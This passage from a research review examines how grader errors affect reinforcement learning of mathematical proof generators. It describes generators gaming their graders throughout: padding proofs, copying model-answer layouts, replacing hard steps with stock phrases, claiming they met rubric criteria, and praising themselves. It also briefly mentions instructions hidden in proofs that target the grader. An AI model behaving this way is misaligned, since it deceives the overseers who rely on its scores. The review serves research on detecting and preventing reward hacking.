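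The clearest exception is the random noise in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment. At rates of 15% and 30%, it left the generator worse than before training, and about as bad as the padding did. This is partly because the rates apply to single features, so with ten features, a 15% rate affects 80% of explanations. But the noise should still have left a usable signal, so if it averaged out, the generator should have learned more slowly rather than become worse. Suppose three features matter, and compare an explanation that cites exactly those three with one that cites all ten. Their true rewards are 1.00 and 0.46. With 15% noise, their average scores would be about 0.77 and 0.44, so the precise explanation would still be well ahead.

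The optimiser may be responsible, because random errors cancel only over many responses, and large updates can push a short run in the wrong direction before that happens. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed the limit on the size of each update, the 15% run collapsed to 0.083. Something similar may explain another exception in Gupta and Joshi's review, in which a Llama generator collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of its rewards, even though J was still 0.4.

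There is also a theoretical objection. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that random errors lead training to a worse end point, not just a later one. Gupta and Joshi trace part of this disagreement to the penalty for drifting from the original generator. In the simplest version of that penalty, with strength β and no division by the standard deviation, the best trade-off multiplies the generator's original odds of being right by

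$$e^{J/\beta}$$

If accuracy starts at 20% and the penalty β is 0.25, training with a perfect grader raises accuracy to 93%, but training with one that randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts raises it to only 73%, however long training lasts. With β = 0.01, the difference almost disappears. Random errors can therefore lower final accuracy when the penalty is strong or training is short.

### Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm

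Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives. They trained generators of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K final answers, with random false-positive and false-negative rates from 0% to 50% and 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. More attempts raised accuracy, but generators trained with grading errors still scored lower than those trained without errors on the same number of attempts.

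The paper's fitted equations do not support its conclusion about false negatives. For the smaller generator, a 30% false-positive rate lowers final accuracy by 6 points, and a 30% false-negative rate lowers it by 2. For the larger one, the equation predicts that either error alone would raise accuracy by about 8 points. This is hard to believe, and may be an artefact of fitting a simple curve to accuracy that falls steeply when both error rates are high. Each setting was run only once.

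Other experiments, however, found false positives more damaging than false negatives. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter generator averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a perfect grader, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives, over three runs each. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems. With J held at 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% for a perfect grader.

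Rad and colleagues' formula suggests that the answer depends on how often the generator is right. These are the differences it gives between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses:

| Generator's accuracy | Perfect grader | 20% false positives | 20% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

When the generator is usually wrong, false positives obscure its few real successes. False negatives do similar damage when it is usually right. This fits the low accuracy in Rad and colleagues' experiment and the greater harm from false positives in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' smaller generator. A generator learning to prove hard theorems is usually wrong, so even random false positives should hurt it more than false negatives.

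A generator can often work around a systematic false negative by changing its behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues' grader rejected every answer written in English, one of the two generators switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that stopped the language detector from identifying the text as English. Both learned the arithmetic after a delay. If the grader rejects every correct response to a class of problems, no workaround is possible, because the generator gets no useful signal on those problems.

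This broadly supports MiniMax's preference for graders that err towards rejection, but rejecting correct work can also hurt training. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment by Xu and colleagues in which correcting a rule-based grader's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. On a hard problem, a strict proof grader may reject the only correct proof in a group, which can leave GRPO with no training signal.

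## What developers reported from training models to write proofs

Most of the controlled training experiments used final answers and small generators. Several developers have also published accounts of training on full proofs, some with much larger models. These runs are closer to the real problem but harder to interpret, because proofs have no answer key and long runs are too expensive to repeat.

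### MiniMax's M2 run

MiniMax has given the most detailed account of a run that went wrong. Before building M3, the company ran a long reinforcement-learning experiment on proofs with its M2 series. A single grader scored each proof against a marking scheme, and the training metrics looked healthy for several hundred iterations. When Chen and colleagues examined the proofs more closely, they found reward hacking, in which a generator learns to raise its grader score without its proofs becoming more correct.

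Chen and colleagues compared the training scores with an independent grader's. The share of proofs that scored high in training but low with the independent grader, by the cut-offs given earlier, rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. They call this the false-positive rate, but they define it as a share of all sampled proofs, and it would be higher as a share of wrong proofs. If half of the proofs were wrong, for example, 8.0% of all proofs would be 16% of the wrong ones.

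The proofs also grew from an average of about 3,500 characters to 10,000, and the hidden reasoning grew even faster. Features such as numbered step headings and a "Verification" section spread to 70–80% of outputs. The share of proofs that opened with "To prove" or "To solve" fell from about 80% to 10%, while the share that opened with "We are given" rose from about 10% to 90%.

Chen and colleagues identify four patterns behind the rising scores. Longer proofs include more of the marking scheme's keywords and make gaps harder to spot. A familiar layout makes a proof look like a model answer. Stock phrases replace the hardest steps, as in the Russian olympiad proof described at the beginning. Finally, the generator learns the particular grader's preferences and weaknesses, including the phrasing it rewards and the errors it tends to overlook. This pattern overlaps with the others, since a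 grader's preferences can include long proofs or numbered steps.

The training grader gave full marks to one proof that relied on layout instead of mathematics, while the second grader gave it 0.1 out of 1. The problem asked whether tiles of a certain shape could cover two rectangular floors evenly, but the figure showing the shape was missing. The generator assumed the shape was a 2 × 2 square, partly because it thought the two floors should have different answers and this shape gave them. It dismissed other shapes by claiming to have checked them. Nobody could have solved the problem as stated, so it should not have been in the training set.

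The third pattern also occurs in other training that uses rubrics. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a generator increasingly claimed that its responses met the rubric's criteria even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. When the researchers told the grader not to reward such claims alone, the rubric score of the responses they examined fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### Who checked the proofs with full marks

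Chen and colleagues also checked 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 that had received full marks in training. A second grader rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. Its average score was 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training grader.

They call the second grader an "expert judge", but it was almost certainly a language model rather than a mathematician, because they write that they prompted it with the problem, the reference solution and the marking scheme. They do not name the model.

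Its mistakes are a reason for caution. Besides its false counterexample to the Russian olympiad proof, it made an elementary mistake on problem 5 of the 2010 IMO, which starts with six boxes holding one coin each. One move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next. The other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The question is whether a series of moves can empty the first five boxes and leave exactly $2010^{2010^{2010}}$ coins in the sixth.

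The generator gave the official answer, yes, but only asserted the main step. The second grader scored the proof 0.05 and incorrectly gave the answer as no. Its reasoning relied on the false claim that if coins in the six boxes have weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, every move preserves the total weight modulo 2011. Moving from the first box to the second removes a weight of 1 and adds 4, which changes the total by 3.

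In both cases the low score still seems fair, because the proof left out its main argument. But two of the four verdicts that Chen and colleagues publish contain basic errors, so the 17% is not equivalent to a result from expert marking. Even if every verdict were right, the sample is so small that 5 correct proofs out of 30 would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 34%.

The audit covers only one period of training, so it cannot show whether full marks were more reliable earlier. The rise from 2.9% to 8.0% is better evidence that training made the problem worse, although it also depends on a second grader. This increase does not establish that correctness stopped rising, because correctness can rise while the hacked share grows, as Moya and colleagues' equation implies. Chen and colleagues write that the model was not really becoming more correct, but none of the measures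 they plot tracks correctness directly.

MiniMax responded by building a dashboard of nine warning signs. They include the gap between training and evaluation scores, changes in length, repeated templates and openings, stock phrases, and how often the hidden reasoning contains self-corrections such as "Wait". These signs can reveal suspicious changes in the generator, but someone still has to check whether its proofs are wrong.

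### The graders MiniMax built for M3

For M3, Chen and colleagues replaced the single grader with a four-layer system:

1. Simple rules give zero to empty proofs, unfinished reasoning, repeated boilerplate and outputs over the length limit. These proofs never reach a grader.
2. A strong external model rewrites each remaining proof in a uniform style, removing stock openings, step headings and verification sections.
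3. Three graders score the rewritten proof in parallel. Two use the marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without it. The three set-ups use two different models.
4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The second layer removes most of the reward for layout, because the layout no longer reaches the graders. But the rewriting model may fill a gap or break a valid step, in which case the graders score an argument that the generator did not write. The grader without a marking scheme is meant to catch proofs that mention every checkpoint without establishing them.

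MiniMax also discards any group of attempts whose scores are nearly equal. Its training method, a variant of GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Without the filter, scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72 would produce essentially the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, even though a difference of 0.02 is probably noise.

The system calls several leading models to grade each proof, which takes from a few seconds to tens of seconds. Chen and colleagues say this noticeably slows training, but they consider more trustworthy rewards worth the delay.

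MiniMax reports no experiment that removes one layer at a time, so it is unclear which layers are worth including. The layers' combined effect is uncertain too, because M3 was a newer model and MiniMax also filtered and rebalanced its training problems.

The best evidence for M3 comes from an expert review of its final proofs for the 12 problems of the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO. The experts confirmed that all nine proofs with a score of 7 were complete and correct. However, Chen and colleagues' MaxProof system had selected these proofs after generating, revising and grading many candidates, so the result is weak evidence of how often the graders accepted wrong proofs during training.

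The experts also found that M3 relied on exhaustive case analysis for three fairly routine problems and got full marks without finding the central idea. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because a generator that must satisfy every grader learns to write the most defensible argument. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model with more lenient graders.

MiniMax also used these graders' output to train M3 to grade and repair proofs. For grading, M3 was trained to reproduce the criticism and verdict behind the lowest score. For repair, it was trained on corrected proofs that the same graders had approved. Chen and colleagues see it as an advantage that writing, grading and repair share one standard of correctness. But if all three graders miss the same kind of error, M3 could learn to make that error in its proofs and to overlook it when grading or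 repairing them.

### QED-Nano, where benchmark scores rose too

Qu and colleagues' QED-Nano run, published in April 2026, resembled the M2 run in its basic design and also used a single grader, GPT-OSS-20B, with marking schemes. The researchers applied no penalty for drifting from the original generator. Yet the training reward and the scores on two proof benchmarks rose together.

The finished model went through two main stages. The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model worked in several turns, summarising its progress after each one and continuing from the summary. These are the average scores, without extra search at test time:

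| Stage | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Reinforcement learning added nearly 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where fine-tuning had already produced most of the improvement. Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded both benchmarks. It had also written the marking schemes for training and supplied some of the reference grades that Qu and colleagues used to choose the training grader. The benchmark scores are therefore not fully independent of the training reward, and mistakes that Gemini tends to overlook could have inflated both.

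IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence of real progress because it has an answer key. Accuracy on it rose by 10 points during reinforcement learning, even though the training included no answer-only questions. The generator must have improved at solving problems, although the gain doesn't show how much more rigorous its proofs became.

An experienced evaluator from the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The evaluator agreed with Gemini's grades on most problems, though Gemini sometimes graded slightly more generously. Their grades differed sharply on one proof for the 2025 IMO, which the evaluator rejected because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues do not regard this as hacking because other models often tried similar calculations.

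This check is useful because a human evaluator read the proofs, but it tested agreement with Gemini, while the generator had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. A direct test for reward hacking would compare the evaluator's marks with GPT-OSS-20B's scores on proofs from the beginning and end of training.

Chen and colleagues claim that a long run with one grader and a marking scheme will "with high probability" end in reward hacking. QED-Nano is some evidence against this, but several things could explain the different outcomes. Its generator was small, so it may have been less able to find the grader's weaknesses. The run may also have been too short for reward hacking to appear. Finally, Qu and colleagues removed problems with images, which would have excluded the tile problem, and problems that the original model never solved. If the grader accepts a proof for a problem the model never solved,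 that proof is especially likely to be a false positive.

They also tested five prompts for the grader on 438 proofs marked by people, and chose a strict one with instructions to follow the marking scheme closely. Its average error was 1.21 points out of 7, compared with 1.43 for a more permissive version. They calculated these errors after subtracting the average score for each problem, as GRPO does, so uniform harshness did not count as error. An error of more than a point is still substantial, which fits the earlier evidence that training can succeed with an inaccurate grader.

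QED-Nano also shows that output length is an unreliable sign of reward hacking. When Qu and colleagues trained the original model with reinforcement learning, its outputs became longer as its benchmark scores improved, which a developer relying on length alone could have mistaken for reward hacking. When they fine-tuned the model first, it tended to ramble for hundreds of thousands of tokens, and reinforcement learning then made its outputs shorter.

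### SU-01 and the risk of replaying a lucky proof

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, it had only 200 steps of reinforcement learning, in two stages. The first stage rewarded correct final answers. In the second, DeepSeekMath-V2 read each full solution, except those to physics problems, and accepted or rejected it.

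| Stage | IMO-ProofBench, basic | IMO-ProofBench, advanced | AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.8% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.6% | 14.8% | 59.8% |
| After final-answer training | 76.7% | 25.2% | 77.2% |
| After proof-graded training | 77.1% | 38.1% | 77.5% |

Much of the improvement in proofs came before any proof grader supplied a reward. Training on final answers added 19 points on the basic proofs and 10 on the advanced ones. Training with the proof grader then added 13 points on the advanced proofs but hardly changed the other scores. This suggests that developers can do part of the training with an answer key, which is harder to exploit, and use the proof grader later. But the stages always ran in the same order, so it is not clear how much each would have contributed alone.

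Li and colleagues report no reward hacking. As a precaution, a filter checked each response before grading for stray formatting tokens, broken reasoning markers and severe repetition, and substituted a fallback answer if it found any. This stopped the generator from earning rewards through malformed text that confused the grader, but the filter could not catch a fluent proof with a missing step.

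Another part of the method could have made false positives worse. When the grader accepted exactly one of eight attempts at a problem, the system stored that attempt and later trained on it again. This was meant to preserve rare successes on hard problems, but an accepted proof is most likely to be wrong on such problems, as the earlier calculation of a grader's precision showed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors remain, but argue that a proof accepted by their grader is safer to reuse than a solution that only has the right final answer. They are probably right, but that does not make the stored proofs reliable. The system stopped replaying a problem once at least four new attempts succeeded, and flawed proofs would also meet this condition if the generator learned to exploit a blind spot in the grader often enough.

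Human experts marked SU-01's proofs for the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO after it had used extra computing time to check and revise them. It scored 35 out of 42 on each contest, with full marks on ten of the 12 problems overall. These results show that the complete system can write correct olympiad proofs, but not how much the proof-graded stage contributed, because the experts did not mark proofs from both before and after that stage.

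### Official marks for NVIDIA's system

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a much larger run at NVIDIA, with a 550-billion-parameter model and 2,048 attempts per batch. They trained on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by another language model. The training reward rose, and so did the score on 133 separate proof problems, which GPT-5.5 graded. The report mentions no reward hacking.

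NVIDIA then entered a system built from three versions of the model in the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its proofs. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its proofs for problems 3 and 6 received one point each, and the other four received full marks.

The system's own graders had estimated a total of about 32, as did a separate panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In both cases, the excess came entirely from problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models probably share a blind spot.

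An excess of two points is small, and two problems are too few to estimate how common such errors are. But the agreement is worrying because developers often use a model from another company as the gold standard. If both models miss the same mistakes, a generator can learn to make them while both scores rise. GPT-5.5 was on the panel that overrated these proofs, so the rising scores on the 133 problems may include the same kind of error.

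Moshkov and colleagues found a clearer mistake in their development tests. One proof relied on rearranging columns as if this would not affect the result, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions of NVIDIA's model gave the proof full marks in all eight grading attempts, while the separate panel of models gave it zero. SU-01's failed proof of problem 6 at the 2025 IMO also depended on an invalid rearrangement of columns. This could be a natural mistake on such problems, or both models could have picked it up from training on proofs by DeepSeek models.

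Repeated revision does not always remove such mistakes. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites work by Dang and colleagues in which a system kept revising its proofs until it settled on a wrong one that both its generator and its grader rated as essentially correct.

### No control runs, and developers choose what to publish

None of these developers trained the same initial generator with different proof graders and then had experts mark the results. The M2 and QED-Nano runs differed in their generators, graders, problems and training methods, so comparing them cannot show why one went wrong. The success of M3, SU-01 or NVIDIA's system also cannot show that any particular precaution prevented reward hacking.

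A second language model can only partly replace expert marking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in the second model would shift its scores up or down, but would not make them fall while the training score rises. Constant bias is therefore an unlikely explanation for a divergence like the one in the M2 run. However, the second model's errors may change as the generator's style changes, which could create a false alarm or hide a real problem.

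Developers also choose which runs to describe. MiniMax disclosed the M2 failure when it presented M3, and the failure helped justify M3's more elaborate grading system. A company with a successful model has less reason to publish its failed runs. These reports therefore cannot show how often reward hacking happens, and a report may not mention hacking simply because nobody looked closely.

The precautions in some reports suggest that developers expect problems with grading. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on textbook proofs with GLM-5.2 as the grader. The grader's prompt includes a warning about instructions hidden in a proof, such as a request to "focus only on the conclusion". The warning suggests that the developers considered such attacks plausible, but it isn't evidence that their generator produced any.

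Developers could learn much more from a fairly small amount of expert marking. They could save proofs that the grader gave full marks at the beginning and end of a training run, then have mathematicians mark them without knowing which period each came from. With 30 proofs from each period, a fall in the share of correct proofs from 50% to 17% would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the mathematicians also marked a random sample of all proofs from each period, developers could see whether the generator had become more correct overall, even if its highest scores had become less trustworthy.

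## Tests of graders given reference solutions and marking schemes

Developers can't afford to have experts mark every proof in a training run, but many can give the automated grader a reference solution, a marking scheme or both, as a human examiner would have. Without them, the grader has to work out what a complete proof must contain. If it can't solve the problem, it can only judge how plausible the proof looks, and a fluent proof can look very plausible even when its hardest step is missing. With a reference solution, the grader can identify the key steps and check whether the proof establishes them.

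Ma and colleagues had o3 grade one of its own proofs, for problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam competition. With no other material, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. When given a reference solution and a marking scheme, it identified an inequality in the proof that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

### How much each kind of context helps

Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders on 435 expert-marked proofs, three for each of 145 competition problems. The table shows each grader's mean error, which is the average absolute difference in points between its mark and the experts' mark.

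| Grader | No context | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave proofs 0.92 points too many on average. With both, the average excess fell to about zero. Without this context, o3 over-marked proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. For proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with context than without. The missing context therefore moved o3's marks for both good and bad proofs towards the middle of the scale.

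The over-marking was also large, at 1.4 points, on problems that o3 couldn't solve well itself. This fits the idea that a grader grades on plausibility when it lacks the solution. However, such problems also tend to get worse proofs, so the two effects are hard to separate.

A marking scheme helped much more than a reference solution. For DeepSeek-R1, a reference alone barely reduced the error, and the model still over-marked by 2.45 points. To use a reference, a grader must decide which steps matter and recognise them in a proof that may use different notation or order. A marking scheme already identifies the steps that matter.

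Five of the six graders did best with the marking scheme alone. Adding the reference solution raised all six graders' average marks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This corrected o3's slight harshness but made most of the others too lenient. One possible reason is that graders are more likely to treat a step as present in the proof when it appears in the reference.

These errors measure whether the marks are at the right level, but best-of-n and GRPO depend mainly on how the grader ranks proofs of the same problem. Ranking improved less. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they match and around 0 when they are unrelated. For o3, it rose from 0.44 with no context to 0.50 with both a reference solution and a marking scheme. This is a rough measure because there were only three proofs per problem. The smaller improvement in ranking may still help explain why the NVIDIA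 researchers who reused Ma and colleagues' best-of-n proofs found no gain in selection from references or marking schemes, although Ma and colleagues did.

The graders had the same marking schemes as the experts, so some of the improvement could come from sharing the experts' views on partial credit rather than from finding more errors. When Ma and colleagues replaced the schemes with new model-written ones, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on the model. The error with a reference solution alone was 1.33, so the new schemes provided less than half of the original schemes' benefit. The ranking of proofs hardly changed, with a tau of 0.52 or 0.46.

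### Deriving the scheme from reference solutions

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, tested schemes that the human markers had not used. Their system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, works in five steps:

1. It groups the available reference solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group most similar to the proof.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into main ideas and smaller steps.
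4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference, and awards the points.

The second step is meant to avoid penalising a proof for taking a different route from the official solution, provided someone has published a solution by that route. The system can reuse the results of steps 1, 3 and 4 for every proof of a problem, which would reduce the computation needed in training.

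The researchers used two collections of proofs. One contained proofs by 12 models for the 2025 IMO and USAMO, taken from the MathArena website. The other contained Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs of 90 problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the contest's problems are chosen. These are the mean errors in points:

| Grading method | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
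| Reference solution only | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference solution and derived scheme (four versions) | 1.26–1.50 | 1.19–1.36 |

Human marks differed from their mean by an average of 1.87 points on MathArena and 1.68 on the Shortlist. A grader that gave every proof the average mark would therefore have had a smaller average error than Gemini without a reference on both collections. Averaging repeated grades did not consistently improve most versions of the grader, so the gain from derived marking schemes did not come simply from more computation.

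The model derived each marking scheme from the reference solutions, so the scheme added little information to them. The benefit seems to come from working out what a proof must establish before grading it. However, the prompt without a scheme defined 3 points as "partial progress" and 5 as "one small flaw", which is more generous than usual olympiad marking. Replacing that scale with specific steps could have reduced over-marking by itself.

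Most of the improvement was on incomplete proofs. Without a reference, Gemini almost never gave less than 3 points, even to worthless proofs. Every method, however, separated nearly complete proofs from the rest fairly well. Better partial credit matters most on problems the generator can't yet solve, because there it can learn only from differences in partial credit.

### How strictly to follow the scheme

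A grader can treat a marking scheme as a guide or as a set of rules. Ma and colleagues found that o3 did best when it could give equivalent credit for a valid alternative route. Strict instructions reduced the errors of o4-mini and Gemini by about 0.1 points, mainly by lowering marks that were too high, but made all three models slightly worse at ranking proofs. The QED-Nano team found that strict instructions helped GPT-OSS-20B even after removing differences in the average mark, so the best instructions probably depend on the grader.

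Strict graders can also penalise original proofs. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's marks for student proofs with those from teaching assistants. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. The model sometimes gave lower marks because a student's approach differed from the instructor's. In training, such a grader would push the generator towards official solutions and away from other valid proofs.

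The marking schemes can have the same fault. Ma and colleagues' experts complained that early machine-written schemes usually gave partial credit only for steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the organisers' scheme instead gave credit according to how strong a bound contestants proved. The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula, which a generator could learn to exploit.

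After the researchers revised their prompts, the experts judged about 85% of the final marking schemes reasonable and of high quality. At that rate, a training set of 5,000 problems, roughly the size of QED-Nano's, would contain about 750 doubtful schemes.

Wrong reference solutions can also mislead graders. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave graders false solutions to 1,151 school and university physics questions. The graders' marks became much less accurate, but their rankings worsened less. The correlation between Gemini 3 Pro's ranking and the human ranking fell from 0.85 without a solution to 0.74 with a false one. Rankings may worsen more for proofs, where one false lemma in the reference could lead the grader to accept every proof that repeats it. Qu and colleagues used a language model to filter out reference proofs with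 substantial gaps before training QED-Nano.

### Errors that remain with full context

ProofGrader, the version of o3 that takes the median of five grades, has almost no average bias, but only because its errors cancel out. It marked 10.8% of the 435 proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Optimisation favours the over-marked proofs, so the errors no longer cancel out.

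ProofGrader sometimes gave too many marks because a proof followed the layout of the marking scheme or because it treated a fatal error as a minor omission. Technical language also contributed to over-marking. Gemini's proof for a 2023 Asia-Pacific olympiad problem used an elaborate argument about heights that depended on certain paths not crossing. The proof never showed that they don't cross, but ProofGrader gave it substantial credit for its overall structure.

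ProofGrader under-marked proofs for different reasons. It penalised errors in attempts that were later abandoned, counted one error against several checkpoints, and deducted marks when trivial steps were not justified. Deducting marks for unjustified trivial steps could encourage longer proofs in training.

Graders may also over-mark their own proofs. With full context, Gemini over-marked its own proofs by 1.42 points but DeepSeek-R1's by only 0.45, and it slightly under-marked o3's. This may be partly because Gemini's mistakes were unusually convincing. DeepSeek-R1 over-marked Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own, and o3 over-marked only Gemini's. Even so, the result is a reason not to use the same model as both generator and grader.

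The limits of these graders affect how researchers report results. Luong and colleagues built a grader that uses a reference solution and marking guidelines, but relied on human experts for all their main results. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO. Annotators had taken correct solutions and planted errors that should lose particular points under the marking scheme. No model agreed with the expert marks as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

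Ospanov and colleagues also proposed a grader that first writes a defence of each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair the most promising ones are. It reduced ProofGrader's error by 14%. But the test covers only six problems. Errors that match the scheme's deductions may also be easier to grade with a scheme than the errors generators make on their own.

### Training against a scheme

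All these tests used fixed sets of proofs, but a generator in training can adapt to the marking scheme. The best controlled evidence of this comes from rubrics for other kinds of writing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on medical and science questions. A grader decided whether each response met each rubric item, and the reward was the weighted share of items met.

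At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the items the grader had just begun to credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With the weaker of two training graders, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

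In 36% of the wrongly credited items, the item had several parts and the response covered only some of them. In another 35%, the grader credited something the response had left unstated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. A proof grader could make any of these mistakes, for example by giving the points for proving a lemma to a proof that only names a relevant theorem. The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions.

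A grader can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work. A model was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

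The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each configuration only once. The panel may also share biases with other language models.

Marking schemes for proofs are less one-sided. Ma and colleagues' schemes include deductions and caps as well as checkpoints. But they still add up the points for each checkpoint, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, identifies this kind of addition as a weakness. In that study, a generator could miss the one important decision and win back the points with unnecessary advice. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the lost quality. The equivalent for proofs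 would be to withhold credit for routine steps until the proof establishes the main one, although this would also remove some of the partial credit that helps a generator learn.

Rubrics can also stop distinguishing between responses. In *OPD Before RL*, where the generator learned to claim that it had met the criteria, all eight responses to a question eventually received full rubric credit in 41% of groups. The paper's stricter grader had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion, which makes an empty claim easier to catch. *Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random selection of criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in a rubric before training starts.

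### Which biases a generator finds first

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a rubric grader to study how a generator finds them. Depending on the bias, a response earned an extra 0.5 for containing certain words, blessings or praise for itself, or for using a particular format. They tested each bias on instruction-following and medical tasks with a 4-billion-parameter generator. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

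The generator found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good responses. Self-praise was more common in poor responses and took more than 450 steps to spread in both tasks. This pattern comes from only six runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator didn't discover the other two biases because it rarely produced the rewarded feature, which fits the earlier work on exposure. If the pattern holds for proofs, a generator should be especially quick to pick up features of good proofs that are easy to copy, such as numbered steps and a "Verification" section, both of which spread during MiniMax's M2 run.

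Self-praise did the most damage once it spread. The medical generator's scores come from HealthBench, the medical benchmark that also supplied its training questions. Its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it trained without an added bias, but fell to 36.1 when the grader rewarded self-praise. The bonus for self-praise was large and added on purpose, so these figures show what a strong bias can do and don't measure how biased ordinary graders are.

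Both groups of researchers also looked for ways to detect the problem. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares outputs from different stages of training without seeing the added bias. Its best version estimated the start of reward hacking to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

The Scale AI researchers compared the probability the generator assigned to rubric-guided responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap between the two narrowed as training made the generator behave more as if it always had the rubric, and stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The method needs no second grader, but Moya and colleagues' argument about training logs implies that it can't establish whether the accepted responses are correct.

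Training against marking schemes does not necessarily fail. QED-Nano's scores on final-answer problems rose during such training, and MiniMax's M3 used several graders, all but one of which had a marking scheme.

### Graders that answer the problem first

Many problems, particularly new ones, have no reference solution. For final-answer problems, Zhou tested a simple alternative in which the grader must solve the problem before judging the attempt. The experiment used the Qwen3-4B generator described earlier, which had learned to write convincing wrong answers to school word problems.

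The grader still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was told to work out the answer for itself. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing, and counted an attempt as accepted only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the grader could see the attempt throughout. Hiding the attempt until the grader had answered gave about the same false-positive rate on the full test set, and the grader still accepted 97% of correct answers.

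The low rate has a mathematical explanation. Let C be the correct answer, A the attempt's answer and S the grader's own answer. The grader accepts only when S = A. If the attempt is wrong, A differs from C, so the grader can accept it only if S also differs from C. Therefore

$$P(S=A \mid A\neq C)\ \le\ P(S\neq C \mid A\neq C)$$

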